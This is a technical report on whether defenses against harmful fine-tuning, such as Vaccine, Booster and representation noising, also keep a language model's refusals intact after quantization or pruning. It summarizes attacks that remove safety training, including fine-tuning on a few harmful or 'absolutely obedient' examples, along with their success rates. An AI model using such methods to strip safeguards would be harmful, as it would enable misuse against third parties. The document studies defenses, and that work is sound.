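# Whether defenses against harmful fine-tuning also make language model safety survive compression

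## Fine-tuning, quantization and pruning as changes to a safety-trained model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by multiplying its inputs by billions of learned numbers, called weights. Before releasing a chat model, a developer usually trains it further so that it declines requests for harmful help, such as instructions for fraud or malware. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) say the most common techniques for this are instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences among answers guide the training. The refusals come from the same weights as everything else the model does, not from a separate filter, so anyone who changes the weights may also change the refusals.

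Once a developer publishes a model's weights, known as an open-weight release, anyone with suitable hardware can alter the model. Most people who do so don't object to its safety training. They want a model that suits their task or fits their machine. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 GB at 16 bits each (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023, *AWQ*), while a single Nvidia B200 processor has 192 GB of memory. The usual remedy is to store the weights with fewer bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes this as part of the default route to deployment for models that run locally or on a tight budget. *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) gives a typical example, fitting a published model onto a small edge-computing board. The original developer cannot check how well these altered models still refuse harmful requests.

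Researchers have proposed ways to train a model before release so that its safety behavior survives later changes, including Vaccine, Booster, representation noising, tamper-resistant training and circuit breakers. In this report, a hardened model has had such training, and an ordinary model is the same model with only standard safety training. Most of these methods are meant to protect against someone who retrains or attacks the model. Few experiments have directly tested whether they also help when a user only compresses it.

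### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Given pairs of requests and desired responses, it adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. This objective doesn't reward behavior that is missing from the dataset, which can include refusals. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that, intentionally or accidentally, makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as an attack on commercial fine-tuning services, where a customer uploads data and the vendor runs the training. When a model's weights are published, users can run the training themselves.

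Fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 330 other harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses rated 5. Training on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, which took only five weight updates, and to 80.3% with fifty. A second attack used ten innocuous-looking conversations that taught the model to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent, so screening the training data for harmful content would not have stopped it. This attack raised the rates to as high as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and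 72.1% for Llama-2.

Accidental damage from fine-tuning is more relevant to a comparison with compression, which is also done without harmful intent. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 for one pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, another benign dataset, did somewhat less damage. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made things worse. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier training or that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, but their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

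A vendor who controls the training can mix refusals into the customer's data. In the same study, adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above its rate before fine-tuning. This works only if whoever runs the training chooses to add the safety examples. The developer of an open-weight model can intervene only before release, so hardening methods are applied then.

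### Quantization

Quantization stores weights, and sometimes activations (the values that pass through the network as it processes text), with fewer bits. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

Take a layer whose weights lie between −0.3 and 0.3. Four bits can encode 2⁴ = 16 different values, so 16 evenly spaced levels have to cover a range of 0.6. The formula in *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) divides the range by the number of gaps between levels, 2ᵇ − 1 for b bits:

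step = 0.6 / 15 = 0.04

The 4-bit levels run from −0.30 to 0.30 in steps of 0.04, and a weight of 0.05 rounds to the nearest level, 0.06. With 8 bits there are 256 levels and the step is 0.6 / 255, about 0.0024, so no weight moves by more than about 0.0012. Lin and colleagues use a slightly different convention, dividing the largest absolute weight by 2ᵇ⁻¹, which gives a step of 0.0375 in the 4-bit case.

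The effect of rounding on earlier training depends on this step. Suppose safety training moved a weight from 0.05 to 0.07. In 4 bits both values round to 0.06, which erases the change, while in 8 bits they end up eight or nine levels apart. Rounding to 4 bits can also enlarge a small change, since 0.079 rounds to 0.06 and 0.081 rounds to 0.10. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) uses the first effect to explain why 4-bit rounding undermines unlearning (training a model to lose specific knowledge). Unlearning changes weights only slightly, so the original and edited weights often round to the same value. Whether refusal training makes equally small changes has to be measured.

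The simplest method rounds every weight to its nearest level. Three refinements recur in the experiments on safety:

- GPTQ, by Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the error in the layer's output.
- AWQ, by Lin and colleagues, scales up the weights that meet large activations before rounding them and scales the matching inputs down by the same factor.
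- NF4, by Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, spaces its 16 levels to suit normally distributed weights, so that they lie closest together near zero, where most weights are.

Two models quantized to the same bit width can differ a good deal in how much damage they take, depending on the method. Lin and colleagues rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, to 3 bits and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Plain rounding raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits brought it back down to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest activations, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights.

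Both GPTQ and AWQ estimate the damage from quantization on a small sample of text, which for AWQ comes from a pre-training dataset. Harmful requests are presumably rare in such text, so a quantizer could preserve fluent writing and still disturb refusals. Kadadekar found compressed models that refused less even though their text quality held up.

Fine-tuning and quantization can also be combined in a single model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights W and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that a layer computes Wx plus a scaled BAx for an input x. QLoRA (Dettmers and colleagues) stores the frozen weights in NF4 and trains the thin matrices in 16 bits. This cuts the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, which can fit on one graphics processor. QLoRA is often used for tasks unrelated to safety. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of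 Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), for example, applies it to labeling proteins.

### Pruning

Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. *ROSE* (2026) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights, from structured pruning, which removes channels, attention heads or entire layers. Unlike rounding, pruning leaves the remaining weights at full precision unless the method also adjusts them.

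Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. As *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) describes it, one threshold applies to all linear layers of the model, and every weight below it in absolute size becomes zero. Wanda, which *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced, also weighs activations. Its score for the weight that connects input j to output i is

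score = |wᵢⱼ| × ‖xⱼ‖₂

where the second factor is the overall size of input j across a small set of calibration text. For each output separately, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores, with no retraining.

Magnitude pruning and Wanda can remove different weights. Given a weight of 0.02 on an input of size 50 and a weight of 0.2 on an input of size 1, magnitude pruning removes the 0.02 weight first. Wanda scores them 1.0 and 0.2, so it removes the 0.2 weight first. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains that Wanda accounts for input size because a few activation dimensions in language models are consistently much larger than the rest, so the weights attached to them matter more than their size suggests. The same caution applies as with quantizers, though, because a weight that matters mainly for harmful requests may score low on ordinary text. How much pruning weakens refusal depends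 on the method and the share of weights removed.

### Measuring refusal

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so lower is safer. Several choices in the definition can greatly affect the result, including the number of attempts allowed per request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR as the fraction of requests for which at least one of up to K responses counts as a success. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%.

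The choice of judge matters even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and scored the responses of three open models in several ways. The attack success rate (ASR) was 96.0% with keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model applied a stricter rubric. Many of the supposed successes on Vicuna, one of the three models, were only English translations of the request. Compressed models are likely to produce more stray text of this kind, so keyword matching could make a model that has only become worse at writing look less safe.

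That stricter rubric comes from StrongREJECT, a benchmark by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024). A judging model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A response that does not refuse and is rated 4 and 3 for specificity and convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. Refusals score 0, as do responses that comply but are neither specific nor convincing. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 responses, this method overestimated harmfulness by 0.012 on average, while searching for refusal phrases overestimated it by 0.484.

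### The comparison that would answer the question

Suppose a hardened model has an ASR of 5% after 4-bit quantization. By itself the figure says little about whether hardening protects against compression. The model may have stood at 2% beforehand and the ordinary model at 10%, so that some or all of the advantage was there before anybody rounded a weight. What would isolate the effect is a difference of two rises:

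(hardened ASR after − hardened ASR before) − (ordinary ASR after − ordinary ASR before)

A negative result means that compression cost the hardened model less. Invented numbers show how much the final ASR can conceal:

| | Hardened, before → after | Ordinary, before → after | Difference of rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection carries over | 2% → 5% | 10% → 25% | 3 − 15 = −12 points |
| Head start only | 2% → 17% | 10% → 25% | 15 − 15 = 0 |
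| Hardening is fragile | 2% → 24% | 10% → 25% | 22 − 15 = +7 points |

The hardened model is safer after compression in every row, but hardening limited the damage from compression only in the top row. The final ASR may be what matters to someone choosing which model to deploy, but it cannot show whether robustness to harmful fine-tuning and robustness to compression go together.

The ordinary and hardened models need the same starting checkpoint, compression method, prompts, judge and number of attempts. Kadadekar's audit compares quantized checkpoints with the 16-bit version of the same model where one is available, but it includes no hardened counterparts. An ordinary model that already answers 90% of harmful requests can rise by only 10 percentage points, which would make almost any hardened model look fragile by comparison. A study should therefore report both models' rates before and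 after compression, along with the difference between the two changes.

These comparisons are also noisy. Souly and colleagues put the worst-case margin for an average score on their 313 prompts at about 0.046, with 90% confidence. A difference between two rises combines four such averages, so if their errors were independent, the margin would double to roughly 0.09. Using the same prompts throughout should narrow it, and so should rates close to zero. Even so, a benchmark of 50 prompts, where each prompt counts for two percentage points, can easily miss a modest effect.

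Loss of capability also complicates measuring safety. A model badly damaged by compression gives no useful help to anyone, so its StrongREJECT score falls toward zero, as it would if the model had learned to refuse better. Fine-tuning can have the same effect. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains why more passes over benign data did not keep increasing harmfulness. Damage can also make a model look less safe. In Kadadekar's results, two quantized versions of the small Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both text quality and refusals, which a refusal count records as a safety failure even if the answers are of little use.

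A general test such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, can detect severe damage to a model's abilities and should be reported with the ASR for all four models. But it does not directly measure whether a model can still give harmful help. To isolate that ability in a study of jailbreak prompts, Souly and colleagues used Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained the safety behavior out of it. Dolphin was willing to answer without a jailbreak, so any drop in its score had to come from lost ability. The same control would work for compression. Researchers could quantize or prune a model that does not refuse and measure how far its StrongREJECT score falls.

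## Perturbation-aware defenses: Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster simulate damage to a model during its safety training, so that later fine-tuning should remove less of its safety behavior. They are meant for commercial fine-tuning services, where the provider trains the model on safety data (harmful requests paired with safe answers) before seeing what customers will upload. Because they act before fine-tuning begins, they also suit open-weight models.

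In the papers that introduced the three methods, researchers gave a pre-trained model safety training on 2,000 to 5,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of an ordinary task and harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. They reported a harmful score, the share of responses to new harmful instructions that a moderation model labels unsafe. This is an ASR with the moderation model as the judge. The ordinary model in each comparison was trained on the same safety data but without simulated damage. This safety training is much lighter than that of a released chat model, so the scores below are not a guide to how a commercial model would behave. The scores are the developers' own results from 2024, and other researchers have since re-tested the methods.

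### Harmful embedding drift

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) grew out of a measurement of how harmful fine-tuning changes a model's hidden embeddings, the vectors that each attention layer outputs as the model processes text. The researchers ran the same safety data through Llama-2-7B before and after fine-tuning and measured the distance between the two sets of embeddings. The more harmful examples the fine-tuning data contained, the further the embeddings moved, a change Huang and colleagues call harmful embedding drift. The loss on the safety data also rose, which means the model had become less likely to give the safe answers.

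A line of algebra connects the drift to the weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and fine-tuning adds a change ΔW, the new output is

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

The drift is the last term, ΔWx. A model trained to keep giving safe answers when its layer outputs shift should therefore also stay safe when its weights change, provided the weight changes cause shifts similar to those in training.

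The evidence that drift causes the loss of safety is only suggestive. In the ordinary model, drift began to rise after about 1,000 fine-tuning steps, and the loss on safety data began to rise after about 1,500. Models trained with Vaccine drifted less and stayed safer. Both patterns fit a causal explanation, but drift and lost refusals could be two effects of the same weight changes, and Huang and colleagues present the causal link as a conjecture.

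### How Vaccine works

Vaccine adds a change εₗ to the output of every layer l during safety training and asks the model to give the safe answer anyway. The objective is a min-max problem:

minimize over w [ maximum over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w, ε) ]

Here w denotes the weights, ε the changes to all the layers taken together, and L(w, ε) the average loss on the safety data with those changes in place. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change whose total size is at most ρ. The outer minimum is taken over the weights to make that loss as low as possible.

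Finding the exact maximum at every training step would be too slow, so Huang and colleagues approximate it. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of εₗ · gₗ over the layers, where gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's embedding. A sum of this kind is largest when the change points in the same direction as the gradient, which gives

εₗ = ρ × gₗ / √(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + … )

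The sum under the root runs over all layers, so ρ sets the combined length of their changes. Suppose a model had two layers with gradients of length 3 and 4, and ρ were 2. The root is 5, so the layers receive changes of length 1.2 and 1.6, whose combined length is 2. The layer with the larger gradient, where a shift does more damage, gets the larger change.

Each training step then goes as follows:

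1. Run a batch of safety data forward and backward through the model and record the gradient at each layer's embedding.
2. Compute εₗ for every layer from the formula.
3. Run the same batch again, adding εₗ to each layer's output, and compute the gradient of the resulting loss with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights with that gradient and discard the changes.

Vaccine perturbs activations and changes the weights only through the normal update in step 4. The procedure resembles sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a general training method that applies the worst-case change to the weights instead. Vaccine needs only safe answers, so a developer can use it without harmful ones.

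The second pass roughly doubles the training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step on Llama-2-7B, but memory use hardly changes. When Huang and colleagues recomputed the perturbation once every 100 steps, training took only 2% longer than ordinary safety training, and the harmful score was 0.6 points higher than with full Vaccine.

### Vaccine's results

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples and varied the share that were harmful. Most of the examples came from SST2, a task of classifying the sentiment of sentences.

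| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, Vaccine | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

Vaccine has the lower harmful score in every row, by up to 9.8 points. Part of that gap existed before any harmful data was added, since Vaccine already scored 6.2 points lower after fine-tuning on clean data. Compared with the clean-data row, 5% harmful data raised the ordinary model's score by 4.0 points and Vaccine's by 0.4. The increases were 6.6 and 5.8 points at 10%, and 11.4 and 14.2 at 20%. By that measure, Vaccine limited the damage from 5% harmful data but did little or nothing at 10% and 20%. With 500 test instructions per score,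 chance alone could separate two independent scores near 50% by about six points, so the 3.4-point gap at 20% may be noise.

Both models gave unsafe answers to more than 40% of the instructions even after clean fine-tuning, so their safety training had not worked very well. Surprisingly, a model with no safety training gave fewer unsafe answers after clean fine-tuning, at 34.2%. Huang and colleagues traced this to SST2, whose answers are single words. After fine-tuning on it, that model answered harmful questions with single words such as "blind," which the moderation model classified as harmless.

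Vaccine also lowered the harmful score on other models and tasks. The score fell from 50.2% to 44.6% on OPT-2.7B and from 49.8% to 43.4% on Vicuna-7B. On Llama-2-7B, it fell most with AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions (67.8% to 54.0%), and least with GSM8K, a set of math word problems (68.4% to 65.0%).

In two smaller experiments, Huang and colleagues varied the size and type of perturbation used in training. Raising ρ, which sets the perturbation's size, from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4% to 44.2% but also cut task accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. Random Gaussian noise did much worse than the gradient-based perturbation. Noise with a variance of 0.005 gave a harmful score of 56.0% and an accuracy of 73.8%, against 49.0% and 93.6% for the gradient-based perturbation with ρ = 2. Raising the variance to 0.1 lowered the harmful score to 37.2%, but accuracy fell to 56.4%,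 not far from guessing on a task with two possible answers.

The fine-tuning in these tests used a low learning rate of 0.00001. Huang and colleagues chose it after noticing that higher rates did more harm to safety without improving accuracy on the task. That is a reasonable choice for a service provider, who controls the settings, but someone who has downloaded the weights can pick a higher rate.

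### T-Vaccine

Vaccine perturbs every layer. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested in *Targeted Vaccine* whether this is necessary by perturbing only the first few layers of Llama-2-7B and then increasing the number step by step. Tiansheng Huang, the first author of Vaccine, was on the team, so the comparison is not independent. The harmful score after fine-tuning was 14.6% with about 20 layers perturbed and 23.75% with all 32. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful data, and Liu and colleagues concluded that these layers matter little for safety and that perturbing them hinders the defense.

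Their method, Targeted Vaccine or T-Vaccine, uses the size of the gradient to choose layers. It needs a small set of harmful requests with harmful answers, 200 in the experiments. For each layer l it computes a score sₗ, the length of the gradient of the loss on this harmful data with respect to the layer's embedding, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pₗ = sₗ / (s₁ + s₂ + … )

Each layer's probability is proportional to its score, so three layers with scores of 6, 3 and 1 would get probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At each training step, T-Vaccine uses the probabilities to draw eight layers at random, runs Vaccine's two passes on them and freezes the rest. It recomputes the probabilities every 200 steps. T-Vaccine uses Vaccine's perturbation formula, but the sum under the root covers only the selected layers, so the whole budget ρ is spread over eight layers instead of 32.

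Freezing layers saves memory because the graphics processor doesn't have to store activations, gradients or optimizer data for them. On Llama-2-7B, this cut peak memory by about 32%, from 34.25 GB to 23.45 GB, so safety training for a model of that size can fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB.

Liu and colleagues repeated the SST2 test on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, and went up to a harmful share of 40%.

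| Harmful share | Ordinary | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 30.9% | 23.8% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 45.7% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 79.2% | 59.9% | 48.3% |

All three models start with harmful scores close to 1%, so none has the head start that made the original Vaccine results hard to interpret, and both defenses clearly slow the damage. Average task accuracy was 94.4% for the ordinary model, 91.6% for Vaccine and 92.0% for T-Vaccine. T-Vaccine's average harmful score of 19.8% was also lower than those of two rival defenses, tamper-resistant training (24.1%) and representation noising (31.1%), in Liu and colleagues' implementations.

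T-Vaccine's benefit depended on the model. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score on Gemma-2-2B was 68.3% for the ordinary model, 34.1% with Vaccine and 25.6% with T-Vaccine. On Qwen2-7B, the ordinary model already scored 2.6%, so T-Vaccine had little room to improve on it and scored 2.4%.

T-Vaccine's memory saving is well supported, but the explanation for its safety gain is less so. If perturbing unimportant layers did harm, sampling more layers per step should eventually have raised the harmful score, but the score stayed between 14.2% and 15.8% as the number of layers rose from eight to 17. Some of the gain over Vaccine may also be due to chance variation between training runs. When Liu and colleagues varied ρ, the harmful score was 19.8% at ρ = 4, 10.6% at ρ = 5 and 16.6% at ρ = 6. Nothing in the method predicts these swings, which are about as large as T-Vaccine's average lead over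 Vaccine (8.2 points).

### How Booster works

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate the attack on the weights themselves. They began by fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on two datasets separately. Purely harmful data steadily lowered the model's loss on harmful answers, including answers to requests it had never seen, and the harmful score climbed. SST2 data raised that loss slightly and left the harmful score almost unchanged. A lower loss on harmful answers means that the model finds them more probable. Huang and colleagues therefore locate the damage in what they call harmful perturbation, a step of the weights along the gradient of the harmful data, and they designed Booster to make such steps less productive. Its objective is

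minimize over w: f(w) + λ × [ h(w) − h(w − α × ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖) ]

- f(w) is the loss on safety data. It is low when the model gives safe answers to harmful requests.
- h(w) is the loss on harmful data, which pairs harmful requests with harmful answers. It is low when the model would readily produce those answers.
- ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖ is the gradient of the harmful loss, rescaled to length 1. Subtracting it from the weights imitates one step of harmful fine-tuning.
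- α is the length of that simulated step, 0.1 by default.
- The bracket is the amount by which the harmful loss falls in the simulated step, and λ, 5 by default, sets how heavily it counts.

If one simulated step takes the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.6, the penalty is 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. If the loss falls only to 1.9, the penalty is 0.5. A fall from 4.0 to 3.6 would also give a penalty of 2.0, because Booster penalizes how much the harmful loss falls in a step, not how high it is.

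This has a result that Huang and colleagues describe as strange. Ordinary safety training raised the harmful loss from 1.58 to 3.92 as a side effect of teaching refusals, while Booster's training raised it only to 1.74. If these are average losses per token (a word or piece of a word), the typical probability of each token in a harmful answer fell to about 2% in the ordinary model but only to about 18% in the Booster model. The Booster model therefore starts fine-tuning closer to giving harmful answers, but it moves toward them more slowly. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on data with 10% harmful examples, the ordinary model's harmful loss had fallen well below Booster's.

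A more direct design would raise the harmful loss so that it stays high even after the simulated step. Huang and colleagues tried this, but the loss grew without limit until the model answered every prompt by repeating a single word.

The exact gradient of Booster's penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a large model. Huang and colleagues treat that factor as a constant, which leaves three ordinary gradients per training step:

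1. Compute the gradient of f on a batch of safety data.
2. Compute the gradient of h on a batch of harmful data.
3. Move the weights temporarily by α along the rescaled harmful gradient and compute the gradient of h again on the same batch.

The weight update combines the gradients as ∇f + λ × (gradient from step 2 − gradient from step 3). In the reported setup, safety training took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary model and 1.06 for Vaccine, and used 8.5 GB more memory than ordinary training.

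Booster trains against a change to the weights, one short step in the direction that most quickly makes harmful answers more probable. Vaccine and T-Vaccine train against the shift in activations that most disrupts safe answers. None of the three simulates rounding or deleting weights, so any protection against compression would be a by-product. The experiments in all three papers are about fine-tuning.

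### Booster's results

The main test again used Llama-2-7B and 1,000 examples, with SST2 as the task, and 1,000 harmful test instructions.

| Harmful share | Ordinary | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 44.1% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |

As the share of harmful data rose from 0% to 20%, the ordinary model's score rose by about 60 points, Vaccine's by 54 and Booster's by 24. Booster's smaller increase is the clearest protective effect in the three papers, and it came without reducing accuracy. Booster averaged 93.0% on SST2, against 92.9% for Vaccine and 90.4% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's average was lower mostly because it scored 81.5% in the clean-data run. Huang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to refuse harmless questions too.

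Longer attacks weakened the protection. With 10% harmful data and 500 fine-tuning examples in total, Booster's harmful score was 3.8% and the ordinary model's was 13.6%. With 2,500 examples, the scores were 50.9% and 75.3%, and Vaccine's was 73.8%, little better than no defense. Booster's training simulates a single attack step, while the fine-tuning runs in the main test took about 2,000 steps.

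Booster's advantage held on other models but was less consistent across tasks. With 10% harmful data, it lowered the harmful score from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B. On GSM8K, Booster and Vaccine performed about equally well, scoring 9.5% and 10.5%, against 23.2% for the undefended model. On AlpacaEval, Booster barely helped, scoring 36.7% against 40.7% for the undefended model, and Vaccine was slightly worse than no defense at 43.4%. AlpacaEval consists of general instructions with full-length answers, and is the closest of these tasks to what people commonly fine-tune chat models for.

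Before any fine-tuning, the defenses did little harm to general ability, except for Vaccine on Gemma2-9B. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 9.5%, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary model and 13.4% for Booster. All of them had harmful scores of 1.5% or less at that point, so safety tests run only at release would show little difference between them.

Booster works in a fairly narrow range of settings. With α at 0.01 the harmful score was 4.7%, and at the default of 0.1 it was 8.3%. At 0.5 it jumped to 72.4%, more than twice the ordinary model's score. Setting λ to 20 gave 5.2%, and setting it to 100 gave 77.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures at large α to unstable training and to a simulated step that no longer resembles a real one. They also found that the best settings differ from task to task, which is a problem for a developer who has to choose them before knowing what users will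 train on. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the same sensitivity as a weakness of Vaccine too.

The amount of data also matters. With 50 harmful examples, Booster's harmful score was 5.1%, but with 20 it was 54.0%, worse than no defense. The amount of safety data seems to matter even more. When Huang and colleagues cut it from 5,000 examples to 500, Booster's average score across five fine-tuning sizes was 45.1%, compared with 23.3% in the corresponding test with the full amount. Using the smaller set, they also combined the methods by adding Vaccine's perturbation to the safety loss and keeping Booster's penalty. The combination averaged 41.2%, which is 3.9 points better than Booster alone and far better than Vaccine alone at 62.1%. Vaccine acts on activations and Booster on weights, so they plausibly complement each other somewhat,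 but 3.9 points is a small gain for experiments this noisy. Booster's default settings gave 8.3% in one table and 4.0% in another that seems to describe the same setup.

### Agreement between the three papers

All three papers test Vaccine on Llama-2-7B with SST2, 1,000 fine-tuning examples and 10% harmful data. Vaccine's harmful score was 48.2% in the original paper, 23.8% in the T-Vaccine paper and 28.3% in the Booster paper. The ordinary model's score varied just as much, at 55.2%, 30.9% and 33.7%, so Vaccine lowered the score by 7.0, 7.1 and 5.4 points. Its benefit at this share of harmful data is therefore small but consistent across these papers, whose authors overlap. The absolute scores depend heavily on the setup, and the experiments used different safety data, adapter sizes and values of ρ. The T-Vaccine and Booster papers differ more on Qwen2-7B, where the ordinary model scored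 2.6% and 25.5% respectively after nominally the same attack.

Later tests have been less favorable to all these defenses. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Tiansheng Huang also co-wrote, found that models trained this way still learn harmful behavior within a few fine-tuning steps. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), models trained with Vaccine and Booster refused every harmful prompt before the attack. Afterwards, the Vaccine model refused only 30% and the Booster model only 50%.

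## Representation noising, tamper-resistant training and circuit breakers

Vaccine and Booster prepare a model for small simulated disturbances. Representation noising and circuit breakers try to disrupt the activations a model needs to write harmful text, and tamper-resistant training simulates entire fine-tuning attacks. Researchers usually apply these three methods to chat models that already refuse harmful requests, such as Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so their results apply better to released models than those for Vaccine and Booster. Representation noising and tamper-resistant training defend against people who retrain a published model, while circuit breakers defend against jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get past a model's refusals without changing its weights.

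### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Representation Noising* that ordinary safety training hides a model's harmful abilities without removing them, which would explain why a little fine-tuning brings them back. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful from harmless question-and-answer pairs using only the model's activations. Harmful fine-tuning made Llama-2-7b-chat comply with harmful requests but did not improve the probe's accuracy, so the attack seems to have used information the model already held. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* similarly argues that these attacks are easy because safety training relies on small, localized structures in the activations.

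Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the harmful information before release. It trains the model to minimize

loss = ℓ_stability + α × ℓ_noise − β × ℓ_ascent

- ℓ_stability is the loss on harmless examples. In the main experiment these were safe answers to harmful questions, so this term preserves both refusals and fluent writing.
- ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers to the same questions. The minus sign means that training raises this loss, which makes the harmful answers less probable.
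- ℓ_noise measures how much the activations on harmful answers differ from random Gaussian noise. Lowering it pushes those activations toward noise.

RepNoise includes a noise term because a model can make harmful text improbable at its output while its earlier layers still represent that text in detail, and an attacker could build on those layers. If the activations were random noise regardless of the harmful text, later layers would have no information about the text to use. RepNoise measures how far the activations are from noise by comparing them with random vectors using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is near zero when two sets of samples seem to come from the same distribution.

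RepNoise applies both harmful-text terms at every layer. For the ascent term, it feeds each layer's activations directly into the model's final word-prediction step and raises the resulting loss. This loss can grow without limit, so the code uses its logarithm, which increases by only 2.3 when the loss rises from 10 to 100. Huang and colleagues also encountered unbounded loss while designing Booster. A mask excludes the words that the harmful and safe examples share, mainly the question, so that training doesn't disrupt how the model processes the question. The main experiment used α = 1, β = 0.001 and 10,000 BeaverTails questions, each with a harmful and a safe answer.

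Rosati and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, but it is weaker than their experiments. They model an attack as a path from the starting weights θ₀ to weights θ* that produce harmful text, and approximate the probability of completing it with a formula whose first factor is

e^(−[L(θ*) − L(θ₀)])

where L is the loss on harmful text. They conclude that raising L(θ₀) makes a successful attack less likely. As printed, this factor moves the other way. If L(θ*) is 0.5, raising L(θ₀) from 2 to 4 increases the factor from about 4.5 to about 33. The conclusion would then need the formula's other factor, which depends on the gradients along the path, to shrink by more. Rosati and colleagues also leave out a term that they say might play a major role.

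### RepNoise's results

In the main test, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 purely harmful examples at three learning rates. A classifier trained on BeaverTails scored the answers to unseen harmful questions from 0 to 1, where higher is more harmful. Every model in the table averaged 0.05 before the attack.

| Learning rate, examples | Undefended | Vaccine | Without the noise term | RepNoise |
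|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.00003, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.00006, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.00006, 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.00008, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
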